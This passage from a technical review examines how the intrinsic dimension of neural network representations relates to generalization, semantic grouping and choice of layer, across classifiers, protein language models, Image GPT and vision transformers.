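where $\lambda$ sets its strength. If the variances are 5, 3, 1 and 0.5 and the target is 2, the penalty is $1.5\lambda$. The network can lower it by reducing the variance in the weaker directions. Kazanskii switched the penalty on only after an initial period of ordinary training.

The experiments covered addition modulo 97, division modulo 97, and composing two permutations of five objects. Each network trained on 30% of the possible questions. The table gives the average number of steps before the network answered nearly all test questions correctly, with the best penalty settings for each case.

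| Network | Task | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Addition | 362,100 | 6,900 |
| Fully connected | Division | 330,900 | 8,400 |
| Fully connected | Reorderings | 300,200 | 12,800 |
| Transformer | Addition | 66,400 | 33,000 |
| Transformer | Division | 89,400 | 48,700 |
| Transformer | Reorderings | 72,600 | 48,900 |

The speed-ups are probably somewhat overstated, because Kazanskii used no separate validation set and reported the best settings from a search. But that can't account for a fiftyfold difference, so the penalty clearly changes when these networks generalize.

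It is less clear that low dimension itself helps. In fully connected networks with 128 units per layer, trained to add numbers modulo 97, a target dimension of 64 gave the best average result and was the mildest restriction tested. Targets of 8 or fewer made generalization slower and less regular. Very strong penalties could prevent it, and starting the penalty within the first 1,000 steps worked worse than waiting until step 2,000 to 4,000. Limiting variation in the weakest directions seems to help more than forcing the representation into very few directions.

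Shrinking the activations also lowers the penalty without changing the dimension, and halving all of them reduces the penalty to a quarter. Normalization inside the networks probably limits this, but smaller activations could still explain part of the effect.

Kazanskii measured dimension with the participation ratio, $(\sum\mu_j)^2/\sum\mu_j^2$, which is 2 when two directions share the variance equally and 1.22 when one has nine times as much as the other. In networks trained without the penalty, this ratio halved after about 15,000 to 25,000 steps, but the networks generalized only after 250,000 to 500,000. So a halved dimension was not enough to make a network generalize soon. Kazanskii also says the dimension stays high for most of training and collapses shortly before generalization, which is hard to reconcile with such an early halving. Kazanskii doesn't claim that dimension is the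 only cause of grokking, and nobody has yet shown that the same penalty works on language or photographs.

*Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2021) penalizes the dimension of the path that a network's weights follow during training. Each point on that path is a set of weights rather than a layer's representation of an input, so the experiment doesn't test whether low-dimensional representations help.

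An experiment on photographs pushed the local dimension of representations upward. Huang, Campello and colleagues (2024), in *LDReg*, were concerned about dimensional collapse, in which self-supervised training produces representations that vary in too few directions. They estimated the dimension around each image from its 64 nearest neighbours:

$$\hat d=\frac{\bar r}{r_k-\bar r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average distance to these neighbours and $r_k$ the distance to the furthest. In a uniformly filled ball of dimension $d$, the average distance from the centre is $d/(d+1)$ times the radius, so the formula gives $d$. If the furthest neighbour is at distance 1 and the average is 0.95, the estimate is 19. Their method adds a reward to training that grows with the average logarithm of this estimate.

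They applied it to several training methods. SimCLR trains a network to give altered versions of the same photograph similar representations and different photographs dissimilar ones. BYOL trains a network to predict one altered version's representation from another's, and MAE trains one to fill in hidden parts of images. The accuracies come from linear probing on ImageNet.

| Architecture | Training method | Local dimension, before and after | Accuracy, before and after (%) |
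|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR | 18.8, 20.0 | 64.3, 64.8 |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR, tuned | 24.9, 26.1 | 67.2, 67.5 |
| ResNet-50 | BYOL | 15.9, 22.3 | 67.6, 68.5 |
| Vision transformer | SimCLR | 13.3, 13.7 | 72.9, 73.0 |
| Vision transformer | MAE | 25.8, 29.8 | 57.0, 57.6 |

Before the change, BYOL had the lowest dimension and the highest accuracy among the ResNets, as did SimCLR among the vision transformers. This agrees with the correlation Mordacq and colleagues found across 33 self-supervised models. Yet raising the dimension slightly improved accuracy in all five cases. A correlation across networks can therefore have the opposite sign from the effect of changing the dimension within one network.

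The improvements are small, between 0.1 and 0.9 percentage points, and the rise in local dimension may not have caused them, because the reward also spread the variance over more linear directions. Huang and colleagues measured this spread with the effective rank, an entropy-based count of directions, which rose in all five cases. For MAE it rose from 86 to 154, a much larger relative change than the rise in local dimension.

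## Measurements of semantic grouping across layers

The late fall in dimension could track accuracy, but it might also occur in the layers that bring together inputs with the same meaning, whether or not the network then classifies them well. Researchers have tested this by locating the groups of points that form in each layer and by measuring label overlap, the average share of a point's nearest neighbours that have the same label as the point.

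### Finding density peaks

In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) treated the density of points in each layer as the height of a landscape. A group of similar images forms a peak, and the highest pass between two peaks is a saddle. They used 90,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 from each of 300 categories, and mainly studied ResNet-152.

Let $r_i$ be the distance from point $i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The density at that point is roughly

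$$\rho_i=\frac{k}{N\,\omega_d\,r_i^{\,d}}$$

where $N$ is the number of points, $d$ the estimated dimension of the layer and $\omega_d$ the volume of a ball of radius one in $d$ dimensions. A point is a peak if it is denser than all of its $k$ nearest neighbours and isn't one of the $k$ nearest neighbours of a denser point. Every other point joins the group of its nearest denser neighbour.

Some bumps arise by chance, so the method merges two peaks unless

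$$\ln\rho_{\text{peak}}-\ln\rho_{\text{saddle}}\ge 2Z\sqrt{\frac{4k+2}{k(k+1)}}$$

where $Z$ sets the level of confidence. With $k=30$ and $Z=1.6$, the value that Doimo gives in his thesis, a peak must be about 3.2 times as dense as the saddle. The method never uses the labels, so they can serve afterwards as an independent check on the groups.

The method uses the estimated dimension, $d$. The difference in log density between a peak and a saddle is $d$ times the log of the ratio of their neighbour distances. In 20 dimensions, a peak therefore stays separate if neighbours are 6% further away at the saddle than at the peak, and in 100 dimensions 1.2% is enough. Underestimating $d$ understates the difference and can merge separate peaks. This is a risk in the early layers, where the estimates are highest and least reliable.

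### From light and dark images to single categories

ResNet-152 has 153 layers in the count that Doimo and colleagues use, which includes the last pooling step. The density peaks change as follows:

| Layer | Relative depth | Main density peaks | Label overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | light images, dark images | near 0 |
| 34 | 0.22 | a single peak | near 0 |
| 97 | 0.63 | mostly animals, mostly artifacts | near 0 |
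| 142 | 0.93 | the same two, with 97% of the images | 0.10 |
| 145 | 0.95 | related categories, such as dogs or cars | 0.2 |
| 148 | 0.97 | insects, birds, ships and some single categories | 0.5 |
| 151 | 0.99 | many single categories | 0.7 |
| 153 | 1 | roughly one per category | 0.83 |

The division between light and dark images, which doesn't help with classification, disappears first. The network then separates animals from artifacts, which together make up 95% of the ImageNet photographs. It separates the 300 categories only in the last dozen layers. Doimo and colleagues compare this last step to nucleation, the sudden appearance of small ordered regions in a liquid that is starting to freeze.

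Layer-to-layer overlap shows the same break. It stays around 0.95 from the second layer to layer 142, so replacing half of an image's neighbours takes 20 to 30 layers. At layer 142 it drops to 0.55 in a single step.

The broad groups are also still partly visible at the output. When Doimo and colleagues joined the animal peaks there in order of the height of the saddles between them, mammals separated from other animals, and similar dog breeds ended up on neighbouring branches. The training labels don't indicate which categories are related, so the network must have learned these similarities from the photographs.

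An error in the estimated dimension could affect the single peak at layer 34 more than any other result, but a second observation supports the peak. Each image has 30 neighbours in this analysis, so the average image appears in 30 neighbourhoods. At layer 34, one image appears in 75,663 of the 90,000 neighbourhoods. Such hubs are mostly very simple pictures, such as a blob on a plain background. Doimo and colleagues describe the layer as a high-dimensional sphere with a few simple images at its centre.

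Hubs are a known effect of high dimension, but they might also raise the estimated dimension. Two images near the centre of a sphere are almost equally far from any point on its surface. If they are that point's two nearest neighbours, the ratio of the distances is close to 1, and TwoNN gives a high estimate. The size of this effect depends on how often hubs are the two nearest neighbours rather than just among the nearest 30.

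### Timing of the grouping and the fall

The estimated dimension of ResNet-152 peaks at about layer 34 and then falls toward the output. If the fall came from sorting images into categories, nearly all of it should happen after layer 142. But in classifiers the estimate declines gradually over most of the later layers, while label overlap in ResNet-152 takes more than a hundred layers after the dimension peak to reach 0.10. (Doimo's own dimension measurements have no point between layers 34 and 142, so they can't show how evenly the estimate falls over that stretch.)

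The separation of animals from artifacts does begin during this stretch, so the fall might go with the formation of broad groups. That separation is quite weak, however. Doimo and colleagues score the match between density peaks and labels with the adjusted Rand index. If $A$ is the share of all pairs of images on which the two groupings agree, meaning that both put the pair together or both keep it apart, and $E$ is the share expected by chance, the index is

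$$\text{ARI}=\frac{A-E}{1-E}$$

The correction matters because two unrelated divisions into 300 equal groups agree on 99.3% of pairs. For animals and artifacts, the index reaches only 0.22 before the two large peaks break up.

Grouping can also increase without a visible fall in dimension. Doimo and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 on MNIST digits that had been shrunk and moved to random positions. These changes lowered the label overlap of the raw images from 0.78 to about 0.17. The overlap grew from layer 34 onward, but the dimension stayed low and almost constant. It may still have dropped by a few units, since Ansuini and colleagues saw a late fall in their small MNIST network, but there was no drop as large as the one in ImageNet classifiers.

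Doimo trained a ResNet-152 for 90 passes through ImageNet. The dimension profile took on its rise-then-fall shape within about 13 passes, and most of the growth in label overlap at the output happened in the same period. For the rest of training, the dimension of the later layers kept falling, while accuracy and the match between density peaks and categories kept improving. These simultaneous changes could have a common cause, so their timing doesn't show which depends on which.

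### Why separating the categories can't explain the fall

In the single-category profiles of Ansuini and colleagues, the estimate falls even for koala images alone, which is the best evidence that the fall isn't just class separation. Drawing the koala images closer together wouldn't produce this fall either. If a layer moved every koala image to a tenth of its distance from the centre of the group, TwoNN would return the same estimate, because uniform scaling doesn't affect it. Label overlap could rise from near zero to 1, because the koala images would now be far closer to each other than to any other images. The within-category estimate falls only if a layer shrinks some directions more than others, or otherwise changes the shape of the group.

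TwoNN uses only each point's two nearest neighbours. When groups are tight, these neighbours usually belong to the point's own group, so the estimate doesn't measure how many groups there are. If 300 tight groups each vary in 19 directions, the estimate for the whole cloud is about 19, whether the groups' centres lie along a line or are scattered in 200 dimensions. Adding 300 more such groups doesn't change the estimate.

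Doimo's measurements at the output of ResNet-152 fit this well. For 895 categories with 1,300 training images each, the dimension within a category averaged 19, and half of the categories fell between 18 and 21. The estimate for 300 categories pooled together was about 20, around one higher than the average within a single category.

When images from all categories are pooled, the separation of categories can still contribute to the fall in intrinsic dimension. While the categories are mixed, an image's nearest neighbours come from all of them, and the estimate describes the mixture. After the categories separate, the estimate describes the variation within a typical category, which may have fewer directions. This could explain part of the drop in the last layers for pooled images, but not the drop for images from a single category.

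Doimo also checked whether categories with a lower dimension are easier to classify. The dimension within a category ranged from 13 to 29 but had almost no relationship with training accuracy on that category. He concludes that dimension and accuracy are correlated only when comparing whole networks. Yu and colleagues did find a link for individual categories, but it was with the gap between training and test loss rather than with accuracy.

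### Grouping in other classifiers

Doimo repeated the analysis on AlexNet, VGG19 and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet. The table gives each network's accuracy on new images and the two measures of grouping at its output. Accuracy is the share of images whose correct category gets the highest score.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Label overlap | Match of density peaks with categories (ARI) |
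|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| VGG19 | 74.2 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-152 | 78 | 0.83 | 0.44 to 0.55 |
| Vision transformer | 85 | 0.75 | about 0.55 |

(The range for ResNet-152 comes from two trained copies and two ways of choosing $k$.) The vision transformer is the most accurate of the four, but its label overlap is lower than VGG19's. So label overlap distinguishes a poor classifier from a good one but is much less useful for ranking good ones. The overlap was measured on training images and the accuracy on new ones, which may explain some of the mismatch.

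In AlexNet and VGG19, as in ResNet-152, category peaks appear only near the output. In the vision transformer, they form more gradually. Some peaks already contain mostly one category right after the peak in intrinsic dimension, and by block 12 of 24, about 40% of an image's neighbours share its label.

This network also provides the most specific sign that dimension and grouping are connected. Between blocks 8 and 14, label overlap grows while the dimension falls. Between blocks 15 and 19, the overlap levels off at about 0.58 while the dimension rises from 21 to 23. After block 19, the dimension falls again and the overlap climbs to 0.75. These matching changes are stronger evidence of a connection than two steady trends, which would correlate even if they were unrelated. With 90,000 images, the random error in the dimension is below 0.1, so the rise of two units is real for this sample,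 but it occurs in only one short stretch of one network.

### Information that neighbours don't show

Information about categories builds up gradually across the layers of ResNet-152, even though category peaks appear suddenly. Doimo trained a linear classifier on each of several layers to predict the 300 categories, and accuracy grew almost in proportion to depth. Accuracy at separating animals from artifacts reached its maximum at about layer 124, well before single categories formed separate peaks.

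An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose two categories vary equally in 100 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and their centres are 2 units apart along one of them. A straight cut halfway between the centres puts 84% of the points on the correct side. But the squared distance between two points of the same category averages 200 and typically varies by 28, and the average is only 4 higher for points of different categories. A point's nearest neighbours therefore come almost equally from both categories.

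If a network then removes 90 of the directions that don't distinguish the categories, the average squared distance drops to 20 and its typical variation to 9. The same difference of 4 now considerably affects which points are neighbours, so label overlap rises even though the categories haven't moved apart.

A gradual fall in dimension could thus help produce a late jump in label overlap, which would fit the order of events in ResNet-152. On this view, the fall is distinct from grouping but helps it. Grouping also requires the network to keep the directions that separate the categories, since removing them would lower the dimension too.

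### Label overlap in ESM-2

In the protein models, Valeriani and colleagues measured whether neighbours in a representation are distant evolutionary relatives, which have similar structures but very different amino-acid sequences. The sample contained 10,256 sequences from 288 superfamilies in SCOPe, a database that classifies proteins by structure and ancestry. Each superfamily contains several families of closer relatives. Valeriani and colleagues excluded neighbours from a protein's own family so that easily recognised relatives wouldn't raise the score.

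Label overlap is close to zero at the input of ESM-2. It grows smoothly through the early layers, reaches about 0.8 on the low-dimensional plateau, and drops to about 0.4 at the last layer, where the dimension rises again. If the superfamilies were all the same size, neighbours picked at random would give an overlap of about 0.003.

In ESM-2, the overlap is high across the whole plateau and drops where the plateau ends, which is strong evidence that low dimension and semantic grouping occur together. The early layers fit this pattern less well, because the overlap increases both as the dimension rises to its peak and as it falls afterward. Two layers with the same dimension on either side of the peak can therefore have quite different overlaps. The two ends of the network also have similar dimensions, but the overlap is near zero at one end and 0.4 at the other.

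Like the late rise in dimension, the drop at the end probably occurs because the network has to identify individual amino acids, and distantly related proteins can share few of them. *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* provides direct evidence for this. When a 150-million-parameter ESM-2 was trained further on each of six properties of whole proteins, predictions of that property generally improved all the way to the last layer. Without the further training, predictions were best at an earlier layer. The further training also made the layers worse at predicting hidden amino acids. The most useful layer therefore depends on what the network must produce. A good test of whether the low-dimensional plateau is connected with meaning would be to measure whether it moves toward the output in these retrained networks.

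### Searching for distant relatives of a protein

Biologists often look for known relatives of an unfamiliar protein to get clues about what it does. *Nearest neighbor search on embeddings rapidly identifies distant protein relations* describes a way to do this with ProtT5, a protein model that produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each amino acid. The method averages the last hidden layer's vectors over the whole protein and looks for the protein with the nearest average.

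Valeriani and colleagues simulated this search on SCOPe, using a layer from the plateau instead of the last hidden layer. This made the nearest neighbour a correct match about 6% more often, with no further training.

The gain is useful and takes no extra work, but it is far smaller than the difference between 0.4 and 0.8 might suggest. Those two values come from ESM-2, with ten neighbours per protein and only relatives from other families counted, whereas the search used a different model and one neighbour. Finding one good match is easier than finding ten distant relatives, so there was less room to improve on the last layer.

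### Label overlap in Image GPT

In the image transformers, label overlap is highest at a relative depth of about 0.4. It is 0.15 there in the small model, 0.27 in the medium one and 0.35 in the large one, compared with about 0.003 by chance. In the large model, then, 10 or 11 of an image's 30 nearest neighbours belong to the same category as the image, although the model was trained only to predict pixels. AlexNet, which was trained on labels, reaches 0.37 at its output.

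Some of the increase from 0.15 to 0.35 may simply reflect the large model's more detailed pictures, in which objects are easier to recognise.

In the two larger models, the highest overlap lies close to the minimum between the two dimension peaks. In the large model, Doimo puts the highest overlap at layer 20 of 48 and the lowest dimension after block 22 or 23. The overlap falls to about zero by the end of the network.

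The small model's intrinsic dimension rises and falls only once, so it has no minimum between two peaks, but its label overlap peaks at the same relative depth as in the larger models. Semantic grouping can therefore peak without such a minimum. Searching the whole network for the lowest dimension would be a worse way to find the layer with the highest label overlap, because when dimension has a single peak, its lowest values are at the ends of the network, far from that layer.

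In the large model, photographs of one category lie near each other without forming a cluster of their own, unlike at the output of a good classifier. The adjusted Rand index between density peaks and the 300 categories is practically zero at every layer, including the one where label overlap reaches 0.35. The model does form some broad groups, since most of the middle-sized density peaks near that layer contain over 95% animals or over 95% objects.

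### Choosing a layer by its dimension

Researchers often use a trained network's representations as input for another task, and must choose which layer to take them from. Valeriani and colleagues propose choosing a layer where the intrinsic dimension has a local minimum after the first peak. This would be particularly useful for unlabeled data, because estimating the dimension doesn't require labels.

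Results from ESM-2 and the two larger Image GPT models support the rule. The evidence from language models conflicts. In Llama 2, sentences with the same sentiment were most often neighbours at the first local minimum of intrinsic dimension, while in other language models researchers found the richest abstract content at the peak.

Even where the rule works, it may not narrow the choice to one layer. The plateau in ESM-2 covers more than half of the network, and label overlap is about equally high throughout it. Following the rule then only means avoiding layers near the start and end of the network, which a user could do without estimating intrinsic dimension.

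Valeriani and colleagues also cite as evidence for the rule that Image GPT's minimum of about 22 matches the last-layer estimates of ImageNet classifiers. But those estimates range from about 12 to 25, so many values would have matched. The networks also differ in image resolution and in how many positions they average over, and both can affect the estimate. The larger Image GPT models' vectors are averages over 2,304 or 4,096 positions, while the classifiers' last hidden layers average over 49 positions in the ResNets and do no averaging in AlexNet and the VGGs.

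Layers with similar dimensions can also differ greatly in how strongly they group images by category. At the output of ResNet-152, the dimension is about 20 and the label overlap is 0.83, while at Image GPT's minimum, the dimension is about 22 and the overlap is 0.35. Doimo also found that the dimension in a ResNet-152 with random weights decreases from 45 at the first convolution to 18 at the output. This network has learned nothing about categories, but its output dimension is within the range of the trained classifiers, so a dimension near 20 is not by itself evidence of semantic content.

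### Tests on protein tasks

*Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* is the broadest recent test of which layers are most useful. It covers 13 protein models and 15 tasks, from predicting a protein's melting temperature to recognising its superfamily. For 186 combinations of model and task, it compares the layers by training simple predictors on each layer's representations, one kind linear and the other based on the ten nearest neighbours.

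The last layer was the best in only 21% of the combinations with linear predictors and 16% with nearest neighbours. This supports one half of the proposal by Valeriani and colleagues, that the usual choice of the last layer is a poor one.

The idea that a single feature of the dimension profile identifies the right layer looks less promising. For properties of whole proteins, the best layer ranged from 10% to 90% of the way through the network. Shallow layers were best for predicting fluorescence and one measure of stability, and fairly deep layers were best for recognising how a protein folds. For properties of individual amino acids, performance in most models kept improving almost to the last layer, well past the plateau.

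Different tasks on the same proteins usually had similar curves of performance against depth. For example, the curves for predicting where in the cell a protein is found and predicting whether it sits in a membrane had a correlation of 0.98. If the best layer depends mainly on the proteins, their dimension profile might still help to find it. The profile would have to be measured on the same kind of vectors the task uses, because tasks about single amino acids don't use averages over the whole protein.

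Users who have some labels can more simply test every layer. With ESM-2, doing this on 15% of the labelled data was enough to find a layer that performed at least 95% as well as the best one. Choosing a layer by its dimension is therefore mainly useful when there are no labels.

### Vision transformers applied to time series

The clearest counterexample comes from vision transformers applied to time series, such as electrocardiograms, that have been converted to images. In *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification*, Roschmann, Bouniot and colleagues (2025) cut each series of $T$ measurements into overlapping segments of length $\sqrt T$ and stacked them as rows of a greyscale image. They passed the images through unmodified vision transformers, averaged the token vectors at each layer, and trained a linear classifier on the averages.

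The three transformers were versions of DINOv3 and of CLIP and SigLIP 2, which both learned from pictures with captions. Over 128 collections of time series, accuracy was highest at layer 14 of 33 in CLIP, 12 of 28 in SigLIP 2 and 17 of 25 in DINOv3. In each model, the most accurate layer had the highest or second-highest TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension. The correlation between dimension and accuracy across layers averaged 0.70, and choosing the layer with the lowest dimension would have given poor accuracy.

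Roschmann and colleagues used the same TwoNN software as Valeriani and colleagues and also averaged over tokens, so the estimator doesn't explain the result. The pictures are a more likely cause. These transformers learned to recognise the contents of photographs, and their later layers may represent most of the greyscale pictures as much the same striped texture. Those layers would then discard the details that distinguish a healthy heartbeat from an abnormal one. If so, a low dimension means that the network has kept only the features that mattered in training, which helps only when the new task depends on the same features.

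A linear classifier can also benefit from many directions of variation even when they don't bring members of a class close together. Label overlap might therefore have been highest at a different layer.

The correlation of 0.70 deserves some caution because two smooth curves that both rise to a single hump in the middle of a network will correlate strongly even if nothing connects them. The same objection applies to the match between minima and label overlap in Image GPT. Some of the 128 collections also have fewer than 20 training examples, too few for a good estimate of dimension. Still, the most useful layers in three recent models are at or next to the dimension peak, and these counterexamples are enough to show that the minimum isn't a safe choice for unfamiliar data.

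### Entropy as a guide to layers in vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. Many give a language model the output of one fixed layer of a vision transformer, usually the second to last. In *Seeing Before Answering*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried every layer in two such models on seven sets of questions about images and videos. The usual layer was the best in only one of the 14 combinations of model and question set, though switching to the best layer never gained more than 3.4 percentage points.

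They then tried to predict the best layer from 100 unlabelled examples, using an entropy that measures how evenly the representations spread over linear directions. Layers with higher entropy tended to perform better. In the model built on SigLIP, the three layers with the highest entropy included the best layer for each of the seven question sets. In the model built on CLIP, high entropy indicated a good region of the network but was a less reliable guide to the best layer.

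The most useful layers in these vision-language models could still have a low intrinsic dimension, even though this looks like another result in favour of high dimension. Entropy measures linear spread, which can grow while the TwoNN estimate falls, as in the attention heads that Basile and colleagues studied.

The success with SigLIP is also less impressive than it sounds, because always trying the last three layers would have found the best one on six of the seven sets of questions, without measuring entropy or dimension. The best layer was the last of the 27 on five sets and layer 25 on a sixth.
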